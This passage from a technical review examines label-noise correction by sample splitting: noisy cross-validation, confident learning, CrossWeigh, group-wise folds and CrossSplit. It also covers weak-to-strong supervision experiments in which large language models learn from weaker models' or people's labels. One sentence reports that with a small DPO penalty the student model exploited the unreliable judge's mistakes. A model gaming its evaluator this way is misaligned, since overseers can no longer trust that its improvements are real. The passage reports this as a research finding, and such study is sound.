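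The comparison helps as long as the correct label is the most common one for its class. Then Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ² cannot exceed Tᵢᵢ, so precision is at least Tᵢᵢ, the share of correct labels before selection. When a wrong label is more common, selection can lower that share. With 60% asymmetric noise, 40% of the original labels are correct but only 31% of the kept ones are.

These results assume that the supervisor's errors depend only on the true class, are independent across examples and follow the same rates in both halves. They also assume that the network's only errors are those it learned from the supervisor. To test the formulas, Chen and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 labels at a range of rates, trained the deep network ResNet-110 on one half of the data until it converged, and compared its predictions with the labels of the other half. Precision matched the formulas closely for both kinds of noise.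 Agreement and recall were slightly lower than predicted at some rates, as expected of a network that also makes mistakes when trained on clean labels.

With 70% symmetric noise, the network fitted only 58% of its training labels, because random cropping and flipping of the images made the labels hard to memorize. Its answers on the held-out half still followed the supervisor's error rates, even though the argument seems to depend on the network fitting its labels. Chen and colleagues do not explain this result.

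A network that averages over similar examples can achieve higher precision and recall than the formulas predict. Chen and colleagues exceeded the predictions with a smaller network, ResNet-32, trained for only 50 passes. They also repeated the procedure, adding the kept examples to the training data each time. With 50% symmetric noise, the formula predicts a recall of 50% for a single round. After four rounds, the method had kept about 90% of the correct labels, and about 90% of the labels it kept were correct.

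They then trained a final network, concentrating on the kept labels at first and bringing in the others later. At 80% symmetric noise, it reached 52.3% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 36.9% for the best of five rival methods. On a set of web images with naturally occurring errors, the advantage was smaller, 65.2% against 63.6%. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) selects clean labels more precisely by counting the predictions for an example's nearest neighbours as additional votes.

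Developers can also estimate how many labels are wrong from the rate of agreement, which can be measured without true labels. The estimate depends on the noise pattern they assume. With ten classes, 52% agreement is consistent with both 40% asymmetric noise and 28.5% symmetric noise. A developer who assumed symmetric noise would expect 98% of the kept labels to be correct when the true figure might be 69%. Chen and colleagues used the symmetric formula in all their selection experiments, including the one with asymmetric noise.

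*Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) uses cross-validation error on random subsets of the data as a proxy for their share of wrong labels, ε, and models the relationship as linear. For a one-vote classifier with two classes, the expected error is 2ε(1 − ε). This is nearly linear over a narrow range of ε, but it flattens as ε approaches 0.5, where the error is a poor measure of the noise.

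### Confident learning

Noisy cross-validation uses only the class that the model considers most likely. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use the out-of-fold probabilities of all the classes. The basic version of their method works as follows:

1. Use cross-fitting to obtain a probability for every class on every example. Most of their experiments use four folds.
2. For each class j, average the probability of j over all the examples with the label j. This average is the threshold for class j.
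3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. The most probable of these is the example's likely true class. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example alone.
4. Flag the example if its likely true class differs from its label.

The developer then removes the flagged examples and trains a new model on the rest, giving extra weight to classes that lost many examples. The method finds errors but does not produce new labels.

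The thresholds matter most when the supervisor favours one class over another. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dogs and wolves, and the supervisor labels 95% of the dogs correctly but calls 70% of the wolves "dog". A model that learns these rates gives every wolf a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "wolf". Its top answer for every wolf is "dog", so comparing top answers with the labels would miss every mislabelled wolf. The thresholds are about 0.84 for "dog" and 0.26 for "wolf". A wolf's 0.7 for "dog" is below the first threshold and its 0.3 for "wolf" is above the second, so the method identifies it as a wolf and flags any "dog" label.

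Here the method corrects an error that is in the local majority, which voting cannot do. It succeeds because the supervisor labels some wolves correctly and almost never calls a dog "wolf", so a probability of 0.3 for "wolf" is unusually high. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds essentially every error under four conditions:

- The supervisor's errors depend only on the true class.
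- Each label is more likely on examples of its own class than on examples of any other class.
- The model's probabilities are not so inaccurate that they fall on the wrong side of a threshold.
- No example reaches two thresholds at once.

If the supervisor labels every wolf "dog", the second condition fails because there are no correct "wolf" labels to learn from, and no threshold can recover them.

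The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with labels changed at random, at different rates for different pairs of classes. At 20% noise, it flagged 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. When labels could be changed to any other class, removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1% at 20% noise and from 60.2% to 86.7% at 40%. Flagging every label that differed from the model's top answer, without thresholds, gave 89.6% and 83.9%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the thresholds. At 70% noise, no version of the method reached 42% test accuracy.

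Some flags reflect the model's mistakes rather than the supervisor's. When Northcutt and colleagues had people check 500 randomly chosen flags on ImageNet, 58% were wrong labels, images with several valid labels, or classes with overlapping definitions, and the rest were apparently fine. On Amazon product reviews, the method wrongly flagged sarcastic one-star reviews because a simple word-based model scored their praise as positive. The model had never trained on those reviews' labels, but it made the same mistake in every fold.

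Confident learning normally uses out-of-fold predictions, but it can also run on in-sample ones. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared the two in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. They stopped training when accuracy on a noisy validation set was highest, which limits memorization. Each method then selected as many examples as there were wrong labels, and they counted the wrong labels it missed. The table gives results for the simple version without thresholds. The errors were inserted artificially except where the labels are human.

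| Data and errors | Wrong labels missed, in-sample | Wrong labels missed, out of fold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% to one other class | 10.9% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% to one other class | 38.8% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 9% wrong | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 40% wrong | 15.9% | 16.9% |
| Human Activity (tabular data), 20% symmetric | 57.4% | 25.6% |

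Splitting greatly improved detection on the Human Activity data, where the in-sample model had memorized many of its labels. On both image datasets, it made detection much worse when all the mislabeled examples of a class had the same wrong label, the pattern that is also hardest for noisy cross-validation. Pickler and colleagues suggest that the fold models may have been weaker because they trained on less data, and that probabilities may not be comparable across folds, but they tested neither explanation. The best general method in their benchmark used no split and averaged the model's in-sample probabilities over all of training, including the early passes before memorization.

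### Errors that the folds share

The calculations so far assume that errors in different labels are independent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, an out-of-fold prediction that averages other examples' labels has covariance ρσ² with the old error instead of zero. Averaging more labels does not reduce this covariance.

Duplicates are the extreme case of errors that can pass through a split. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a photograph, both with the same wrong label. If the copies land in different folds, the model that relabels one has trained on the other and can reproduce the wrong label from memory. Random assignment separates about half of such pairs with two equal folds and about 90% with ten. Adding folds gives each model more training data, but also makes that data more likely to include the copy.

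Near-duplicates are common even in well-known datasets. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 have a near-duplicate in the training set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) used a broader definition and counted about 8% for CIFAR-10. Most of the classifiers it tested were 99% to 100% accurate on those images.

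*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) measures how much duplicates inflate accuracy in six collections of malicious programs drawn as images. Keeping only one image from each group of near-duplicates lowered test accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points in the four collections where many test images had a copy in training, and by no measurable amount in the other two. The smaller training set did not cause the drop, because adding copies of training images back did not restore the accuracy. In label repair, a model's agreement with a held-out label may therefore only show that it trained on a copy of that example.

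Duplicates are less of a problem if the supervisor labelled each copy separately, since the errors can then still be independent. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found 797 ImageNet validation images that also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set, every one with a different label there. ImageNet's makers had apparently removed duplicates only within each class. A model that memorized the training labels would disagree with all 797 validation labels, but many of those disagreements would not be errors. Of 331 training labels that the researchers compared with a fuller list of valid answers, 219 were also correct.

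### Splitting by group

The usual remedy is to assign examples to folds in whole groups rather than one at a time. All copies of a photograph go into the same fold, so the model that relabels one copy has trained on none of them. The same approach works for several photographs of one object, several records of one patient or several essays from one annotator. If errors are correlated within groups but independent between them, the argument for independence holds for groups instead of single examples.

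But the developer has to know the groups, and the two counts for CIFAR-10 show how much depends on how a group is defined. Groups can also overlap. A sentence may share one name with a second sentence and another name with a third, and keeping all the linked sentences together could put most of a dataset in a single fold.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019), in *CrossWeigh*, deal with overlapping groups by discarding data. Their task is named entity recognition, which means finding the names in a text and classifying each one as a person, a place, an organization or something else. In a sentence about the Chicago Bulls basketball team, a careless annotator might mark "Chicago" as a place. If annotators make this mistake in several sentences, a random split leaves some of them in the training data, and the model can repeat the mistake on the rest. CrossWeigh prevents this as follows:

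1. Divide the training sentences at random into ten folds.
2. List the names that occur in one fold, and drop every sentence that contains any of them from the other nine.
3. Train a model on the remaining sentences, and mark each sentence in the held-out fold whose labels differ from the model's answer.
4. Do the same for every fold, and repeat the whole procedure with three random divisions.
5. Train the final model on all the sentences, giving a sentence with c marks a weight of 0.7ᶜ. A sentence with three marks counts about a third as much as one with none.

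This was tested on CoNLL03, a standard collection of news sentences, after experts corrected mistakes in 5.4% of the test sentences. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for a strong model called Flair. Each score is the average of five runs, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.10.

| How the sentences were weighted | F1 on the corrected test set |
|---|---|
| All equally | 93.89 |
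| By ordinary folds | 93.84 |
| By ordinary folds, with as many sentences dropped at random | 93.94 |
| By folds with no names in common | 94.18 |

Ordinary cross-fitting, which splits the data at random, gave no benefit. The gain came from keeping names separate across the splits. Smaller training sets don't explain it, because random splitting shrinks them too. The gain is only 0.29 points, but the uncorrected scores show the same pattern.

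In the training sentence "Hapoel Haifa 3 Maccabi Tel Aviv 1", for example, the annotators had marked only "Tel Aviv" as the second team's name. Flair made the same mistake on a similar test sentence in all five runs. After CrossWeigh flagged the training sentence in all three divisions and reduced its weight, Flair found the full name in the test sentence in all five runs.

Dropping sentences leaves each model with much less training data. The dataset has about 17,000 training sentences. Ten ordinary folds would leave each model about 15,600 of them, but CrossWeigh leaves about 9,000. With two folds it leaves only about 5,000, and the final score falls to 92.88, a point lower than with no weighting. Cross-labelling always uses two halves, so it may have the same problem. The marks are also unreliable. When the researchers included the test set in the procedure, the method marked 77% of the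 sentences that had mistakes, but only 25% of the marked sentences had one. This is why CrossWeigh reduces the weight of marked sentences instead of deleting or relabelling them.

An annotator's habits can link examples that have no words or images in common. Suppose five annotators each score a fifth of a set of essays, and one of them is always a point too harsh. If nothing in an essay reveals who scored it, a model trained on a random half learns the average, and every new score is 0.2 points too low. If the harsh annotator scored all the essays on one topic, the model can learn to score that topic a full point too low. Splitting by annotator prevents this, because the model that rescores the harsh annotator's essays is trained only on the other four annotators' scores. But the models that rescore the other essays each learn from four annotators, including the harsh one. If nothing in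 the essays reveals who scored them, these models' scores are 0.25 points too low. The average error over all the essays is still 0.2 points, so the split has moved the error without removing it.

Models do learn annotators' habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) split language-understanding datasets so that no annotator contributed to both training and evaluation data, and found that models did not generalize to examples from new annotators. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) trained models on nine annotators' questions about television clips and tested them on questions from a tenth. In nine of ten cases, accuracy was lower than when the training and test data shared annotators. The exception was an annotator whose questions resembled everyone else's, so the test questions were still similar to the training questions. In both studies the annotators wrote the questions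 as well as the answers, which probably makes their habits easier to learn than if they had only chosen labels.

The drop in accuracy is also a drawback. Predicting for a new annotator, name or kind of object is harder than for a familiar one, so a model trained with a group-wise split makes more errors of its own. More of its disagreements with the supervisor are therefore false alarms.

### Errors that no grouping separates

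Errors that occur in every group can pass through a split. In CoNLL03, a sports fixture such as "MINNESOTA AT MILWAUKEE" names two teams, but the annotators marked the first as an organization and the second as a place, with one exception in more than a hundred cases. CrossWeigh keeps "Milwaukee" out of the training data when it checks this sentence, but the training data still contain many other fixtures with the same pattern. The model learns that the name after "AT" is a place, so its prediction matches the annotation. Wang and colleagues left these labels unchanged because they were consistent and broadly followed the guidelines. A developer who considered them wrong would have to find them another way.

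The instructions that annotators receive can have the same effect. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) studied datasets whose instructions included sample questions, comparing test questions that followed the patterns in those samples with questions that did not. Models trained on the full datasets usually did better on questions that followed the patterns. Smaller models averaged 56.4 on those questions and 52.4 on the others. The gap was narrower for larger models (54.8 and 53.4), and on some datasets it was reversed. Splitting by annotator cannot remove this kind of bias, because all the annotators worked from the same instructions.

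Pretraining can also defeat a split. Suppose a language model was pretrained on a public dataset, including its labels, and a developer then fine-tunes one copy of the model on each half of that dataset. Both copies start from the same pretrained weights, so each may already be able to reproduce wrong labels from the half it was not fine-tuned on. No division of the fine-tuning data can prevent this. Pretraining on the inputs without their labels does not cause this problem, because the guarantee allows the model to depend on the inputs in any way.

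The safest choice is a model whose pretraining ended before the supervisor produced the labels. Otherwise, the developer can test the model before fine-tuning, for example by giving it the beginning of some records and checking whether it completes them with the supervisor's exact labels. Borkar and colleagues used a similar check to exclude text that their models could already reproduce. A model that doesn't reproduce the labels may still have seen them in pretraining and be more likely to predict them as a result.

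When a single language model writes all the labels, grouping by annotator is impossible, and any systematic mistake it makes can appear in every fold.

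## Does splitting work when language models learn from unreliable supervisors?

Researchers often simulate unreliable supervision by training a large language model on labels written by a smaller one. The small model stands in for people who supervise a model on tasks they cannot do well themselves. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can measure how many of the small model's errors the large model learns. If the large model still outperforms the small one, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization.

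### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the set-up at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and use it to label a separate set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on the correct labels for those examples. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

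They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On OpenAI's own data about which ChatGPT responses people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

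The supervisor labels only examples it did not train on, so the set-up already contains a split. The split keeps the labels realistically bad, because the supervisor could repeat memorized correct labels on its own training examples. But the split does not stop the student from learning the supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's test accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of one pass through the data.

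The student never trained on the test examples, so memorized labels cannot explain that fall. The student had learned systematic errors, which cross-labelling would not remove.

Stopping training early helps, but how much depends on the labels used to choose when to stop. On the language tasks, choosing with the correct labels raised the PGR by 15 points over training to the end. Choosing with the supervisor's labels, the only ones a developer would normally have, raised it by about 5.

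Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error. They trained logistic regressions on internal features that a GPT-4-family model produced for science questions. Each supervisor used only some of the features and each student used all of them, so a student could imitate its supervisor perfectly.

| Errors in the supervisor's labels | Student's accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Predictable from the features | Little better than the supervisor's |
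| Random, at the same rate | Substantially better than the labels' |
| Those of a 300-feature supervisor, plus random flips | Close to that of the 300-feature supervisor without the flips |

In the mixed case, the random errors disappeared and the predictable ones stayed, without any split.

The fine-tuned language models imitated their supervisors less closely. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last, because future models will probably be very good at imitating people.

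Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, calculate what a student inherits when it fits a linear model with squared loss and has unlimited data. Let f be the function that gives the correct answers and f + e the supervisor's version of it. Let P replace any function with the closest one the student can represent. Then

supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖e − Pe‖²,

student's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖f − Pf‖².

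The student inherits Pe, the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, and filters out the rest. It also adds its own error if it cannot represent the correct function. In one of the paper's examples, two situations differ only in whether the student can represent the large part of the supervisors' error. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 6 if it can represent that part and 3 if it can't. Two students of the same kind can represent the same functions, so even when each is trained on half of the data, both inherit Pe and reproduce it in the labels they give each other.

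### Later evidence on overfitting

In theory, long training hurts under some conditions but not others. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from error bounds that the student should not train too long on weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes one regime where the student beats its supervisor only if the number of weak labels is within a limited range, and another, with a wide enough student, where more labels help. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that early stopping works when data are abundant, though its student does not strictly need it. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) shows that the ability to copy a supervisor is not always harmful, since a student that could imitate its labels perfectly still generalizes well, even when the labels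 look almost like random guesses.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained classifiers to pick out unwanted text in training data. A strong classifier of whole documents consistently did worse than the weak classifier that had labelled its data, but a strong classifier of single tokens did better than its weak supervisor.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained Llama 3 70B on answers to mathematics questions written by a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. To remove errors, they drew ten answers to each question from the smaller model and kept the question only if enough of them agreed. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this filtering raised the larger model's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3%.

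The filter also removed hard questions. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the strictest threshold lowered the average difficulty of the training questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Shi and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned student answer the discarded questions, kept the answers it gave consistently, and retrained the original 70B model on both sets. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 81.5%.

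This is sample splitting by confidence instead of at random, because the student relabelled only questions it had not trained on. But the extra 1.2 points come from comparing training with and without the discarded questions, so they measure the value of recovering hard questions more than the value of the split. They are also the result for the best of several thresholds.

### Iterative label refinement

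Ye and colleagues used cross-labelling in a weak-to-strong experiment. Developers usually train a pretrained language model further in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce written answers to prompts, called demonstrations. In the second, it learns from comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for the second stage, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one and penalizes the model for moving far from its fine-tuned version. A setting called β controls the size of the penalty.

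Iterative label refinement uses comparisons to edit the demonstrations instead. Ye and colleagues had found that a fine-tuned student usually outperforms its supervisor on new prompts. On prompts from its own training data, they expected it to repeat mistakes that it had imitated or memorized, so that its answers would improve the dataset less. They therefore used cross-labelling in every round:

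1. Fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model on each half of the demonstrations, and have each copy write a new answer, the proposal, to every prompt in the other half.
2. Ask a judge to choose between each proposal and the current demonstration.
3. Replace the demonstration where the judge prefers the proposal, up to a share α of the dataset. If the judge accepts more than that, use the proposals it is most confident about.

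After these steps, a fresh copy of the pretrained model trains on the whole refined training set, so it does not carry over errors learned from deleted demonstrations. DPO starts from a model that has already learned those errors, and its penalty keeps the new model close to that one.

The cap α was 0.15 in the experiments with model supervisors. With a cap of 0.05, the labels improved too slowly on GSM8K. Values from 0.15 to 0.30 led to similar label accuracy, but the larger ones made the final model's accuracy less stable from round to round.

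Ye and colleagues built the judge and the supervisor on the same small pretrained model and trained both on one half of each dataset, with correct answers. The supervisor then wrote demonstrations for the other half. To train the judge, they paired each correct answer with a worse one from a partly trained version of the supervisor. The judge compared only answers that differed enough, which on GSM8K meant that they ended in different numbers.

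Four experiments used Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. On GSM8K, the 2B model supervised the 7B model and the 7B model supervised the 70B model. The 2B model also supervised the 70B model on BIRD, a set of database queries, and the 7B model on SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe ones that a model should refuse. Refinement outperformed DPO in all four. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K when the 2B model supervised the 7B model, including results for two versions of DPO that use parts of refinement.

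| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO, with answers from two half-data models | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| DPO, comparing new answers with the demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The difference between refinement and ordinary DPO grows from about half a point to almost four, mainly because DPO gets worse. Refinement gains two points, then loses part of that gain. It remains far below the same model trained on correct answers.

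DPO did improve the student when Ye and colleagues replaced the judge with an oracle that always picked the better answer by checking against the correct one. With the unreliable judge, a small β let the student exploit the judge's mistakes, while a large β kept it from correcting what it had learned from bad demonstrations.

After one round of DPO, the student's accuracy was 32% when it trained on all of the judge's comparisons and 36% when it trained on only the most confident 15%. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* reports a more favourable result for preference training, in which a weak model's most confident choices worked better than a full set of human annotations. The findings are compatible, since Ye and colleagues' student had already learned wrong answers from its demonstrations before DPO began.

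### Time-limited human supervisors

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with human supervisors. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 everyday instructions, and the 70B model trained on these answers. Workers then compared pairs of answers, spending 30 to 60 seconds on each pair. Training included two rounds of refinement, with α = 0.1, and two rounds of DPO. GPT-4o scored the resulting models.

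Refinement improved the model in both rounds. DPO improved slowly with a large β, while with a small β it improved quickly and then levelled off. For more than 20% of the prompts in each round of refinement, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better, though they chose fewer of its answers in the second round. One worker had explained "random forest" as a forest in nature that does not appear on maps. The model instead explained the machine learning method, and the worker who compared the two explanations chose the model's.

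Splitting is well suited to an error like this. It looks like one worker's mistake, so the demonstrations in the other half are unlikely to contain it, and the pretrained model probably knew the term already. Each worker wrote only 15 answers, so at least 67 people contributed. Their mistakes were probably more varied than those of a single small model, but the study did not measure how often different workers made the same ones.

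The comparisons also seem to have been easy, since the results most resembled the simulations with bad demonstrations and a reliable judge. Ye and colleagues suggest testing harder tasks or shorter time limits.

### What the judge contributes

Ye and colleagues tested skipping the judge and using cross-labelled answers directly, which a developer might do if those answers are usually better than the supervisor's. Replacing a share α of the demonstrations with proposals in each round made the models worse in all four pairings, even though every proposal came from a model that had not trained on the answer it replaced.

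A simple calculation shows what the judge adds. Let g be the share of prompts for which only the proposal is correct, and b the share for which only the current demonstration is correct. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the correct answer in these cases. When both answers are right or both are wrong, the choice does not affect label accuracy. Without a cap,

change in label accuracy = qg − (1 − q)b.

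Suppose g is 10% and b is 12%, so the proposals are slightly worse than the demonstrations. Using every proposal lowers label accuracy by 2 points. A judge that is right 70% of the time raises accuracy by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 3.4 points. The judge helps whenever q exceeds b/(g + b), which is about 55% here. Ye and colleagues say the judge has to be right more than half the time. That threshold is exact when the proposals and the demonstrations are equally accurate.

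Less accurate proposals are only one possible reason for the decline without a judge. Ye and colleagues suggest another, model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on unselected output from other models. The regression experiments of Burns and colleagues point to a third possibility, that the errors in one set of labels can be easier to learn than those in another, equally accurate set. The proposals come from a copy of the same pretrained model that is then trained on them, so it may learn their errors especially easily.

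With the oracle judge, the cross-labelled answers were good enough for label accuracy on GSM8K to approach or exceed the accuracy of the 7B model trained on correct answers. The same splitting procedure led to worse models with no judge, modest gains with an unreliable judge and large gains with a perfect one.

Even the unreliable judge had learned from correct answers, so it added information that neither half of the demonstrations contained. A developer without correct answers would have to get that information from people or another source.

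Classification does not always require a judge. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* starts with class labels from a language model and trains a classifier on two collections of text that contain different proportions of the target class. Repeatedly relabelling the text this way produced more accurate labels than the language model's own, with very little human supervision.

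Other researchers use the judge earlier, to select the weak labels before the student sees them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is correct. They trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then applied it to five other sets. The table gives the students' average accuracy. The student OLMo2 13B had a supervisor with 1 billion parameters, and Qwen3-14B had one with 0.6 billion.

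| Labels used to train the student | OLMo2 13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels on which two supervisors agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Weak labels that the network trusts most | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Students trained on the trusted labels did about as well as those trained on correct ones. Choosing labels on which two supervisors agreed worked much less well, and for Qwen3-14B it was worse than choosing at random. One would expect this if weak models make the same mistakes, although agreement may also have favoured easy questions. However, the network needs correct labels for a related task, and it became less reliable when the task's format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

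A judge can also use evidence from the training process. *DE-Venus* (2026), a reinforcement learning framework, includes a method that tracks how often the student's answers match each provisional label during training. It keeps the labels whose match rates change in a similar way to those of examples with verified answers.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) replaces weak labels and judgments with the weak model's comments on the strong model's answers. The strong model learns to answer without the comments as it would have with them. It has no weak labels to memorize, though it could still learn mistakes from misleading comments.

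### What the split contributes

The closest thing to a direct test of splitting is the version of DPO that takes its answers from two models, each trained on half the data. Its accuracy was 0.3 and 0.4 points higher than ordinary DPO's in the first two rounds, almost the same in the third and 0.7 points lower in the fourth, so the average difference was zero.

We can infer little about relabelling from this, however, because DPO begins with a model that has already trained on all the demonstrations and learned their errors. Splitting changes which answers the judge compares, but it does not remove those errors from the model.

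Splitting could help label refinement by giving the judge more to choose from. A student that has memorized a wrong answer to a GSM8K problem will produce the same final number again, so the pair will never reach the judge. A model trained on the half without that problem may produce a different number. The benefit depends on how much a student memorizes during training, which takes two passes through the data on GSM8K and BIRD and four on SaferPaca.

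Splitting helps much less with systematic errors, which Ye and colleagues consider typical of their setting. If the supervisor often forgets to convert minutes into hours, both half-data models can learn the mistake and propose the same wrong number. The judge sees only answers that differ, so even an oracle judge could not correct this one. Refinement can remove a systematic error only where the student fails to imitate it.

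Another experiment by Ye and colleagues is consistent with their view of the errors. They tried three variants of DPO intended to cope better with unreliable comparisons, two of them designed for comparisons that are wrong at random. After four rounds on GSM8K, the variants reached between 33.9% and 35.3% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for ordinary DPO. But the demonstrations were unreliable too, which could also explain why the variants helped so little.

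A developer can keep the supervisor's labels out of the relabelling model's weights by putting a few labelled examples in its prompt. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), a strong model rewrote weak answers this way. On a task that required answers in the style of a persona, fine-tuning on the original weak answers made the model less accurate, while fine-tuning on the rewritten answers left its accuracy about the same or improved it.

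The rewritten answers can still be systematically wrong. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) treats the weak examples as evidence the model uses to infer what kind of answer the task requires. If the examples point to the wrong kind, the new answers contain an error that remains no matter how many examples the developer relabels.

To isolate the effect of the split, researchers would have to run refinement in three ways, with the same judge and the same α:

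- A model trained on all the demonstrations writes new answers to the same prompts.
- Two models, each trained on half of the demonstrations, write new answers to the prompts in their own halves.
- The same two models write new answers to the prompts in each other's halves.

The two half-data versions train on equal amounts of data, so any difference between them would come from whether the models had seen the labels they were replacing. Neither the preprint nor the version that Ye and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 reports this comparison. The instructions for their published code list scripts for refinement, DPO, replacement without a judge and oracle feedback, but none for a model that relabels its own training data. Such comparisons do exist for image classifiers.

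## How much of the benefit comes from the split itself?

Between 2018 and 2023, several groups trained image classifiers on separate parts of a mislabelled dataset and used the classifiers to correct the labels. Their methods also changed other parts of training, so comparing them with ordinary training does not isolate the split's effect. Measuring that effect requires a second run without the split but with everything else unchanged. The few runs that come close to this gave conflicting results.

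### Two networks that have to agree

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Cross Learning on Noisy Labels*, used one of the simplest procedures:

1. Divide the dataset at random into two halves, and train a separate network on each.
2. Use both networks to predict a label for every example in the whole dataset.
3. Where the two predictions agree, make them the new label. Where they disagree, draw a new label at random from all the classes.
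4. Train new networks on the new labels, and repeat if accuracy is still improving.

Each example was in the training data of one of the two networks, so only the other network's vote is out-of-fold. Suppose the first half contains a photograph of a cat with the label "dog", and the network trained on the other half predicts "cat". If the first network has not memorized the label, it also predicts "cat", and the label is corrected to "cat". If it has memorized "dog", the networks disagree, and the random draw picks "cat" only one time in ten.

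Memorization would also replace many correct labels with wrong ones. Suppose 27% of the labels are wrong, each network has memorized its own half, and each is wrong on 25% of the other half. Both networks are right on about 0.73 × 0.75 = 55% of the examples. Nearly all the rest get a random label, so only about 59% of the new labels are correct, down from 73%. The method therefore depends on stopping before the networks memorize, even though it splits the data. Yuan and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of passes or, in other runs, used 5,000 clean images to choose the stopping point.

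They call the random labels a key to the method's success, because a random draw turns a patterned disagreement into a random error. The table gives test error rates for the runs without clean images, which used one round of relabelling. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. A tenth of the reassigned labels were correct by chance, so reassigning 30% of the labels made 27% of all labels wrong.

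| Labels reassigned at random | MNIST, ordinary training | MNIST, cross learning | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, cross learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.29% | 2.00% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 3.76% | 2.54% | 30.6% | 28.1% |
| 70% | 6.60% | 3.58% | 40.4% | 33.8% |

The method helped most when there were many errors to remove. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of labels reassigned, the network's error rate was almost as high as the labels', and further rounds made it steadily worse.

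These gains come from relabelling, random labels and splitting together. Yuan and colleagues did not test the same agreement rule with two networks trained on all the data, so we cannot tell how much the split added. The only aspect of the split they varied was its timing, and keeping one partition throughout worked slightly better than drawing a new one each round.

### A split that lasts through training

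CrossSplit, the method of Kim and colleagues, keeps two networks on separate halves and updates the labels after every pass through the data:

1. Divide the dataset at random into halves A and B.
2. Warm up both networks on the whole dataset, with the given labels. This takes 10 passes on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100, out of 300.
3. For each example in A, mix the given label with the prediction of the network assigned to B, its peer.
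4. Train A's network for one pass on these soft labels. Train it on the images in B as well, but without their labels.
5. Do the same for B with the roles reversed, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until training ends.

CrossSplit uses a common technique for training on unlabelled images, which is to make the network give the same answer for two distorted versions of an image. This recovers some of what each network loses by training on only half of the labels.

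In step 3, let yᵢ be the given label of example i, written as a probability of 1 for one class, and let pᵢ be the peer's probabilities. The new label is

sᵢ = βᵢpᵢ + (1 − βᵢ)yᵢ, with βᵢ = γ(dᵢ − 0.5) + 0.5.

The weight βᵢ grows with dᵢ, which measures how much the peer's prediction disagrees with the given label. Its basis is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions, rescaled separately for each class:

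dᵢ = (JSDᵢ − JSDmin) / (JSDmax − JSDmin).

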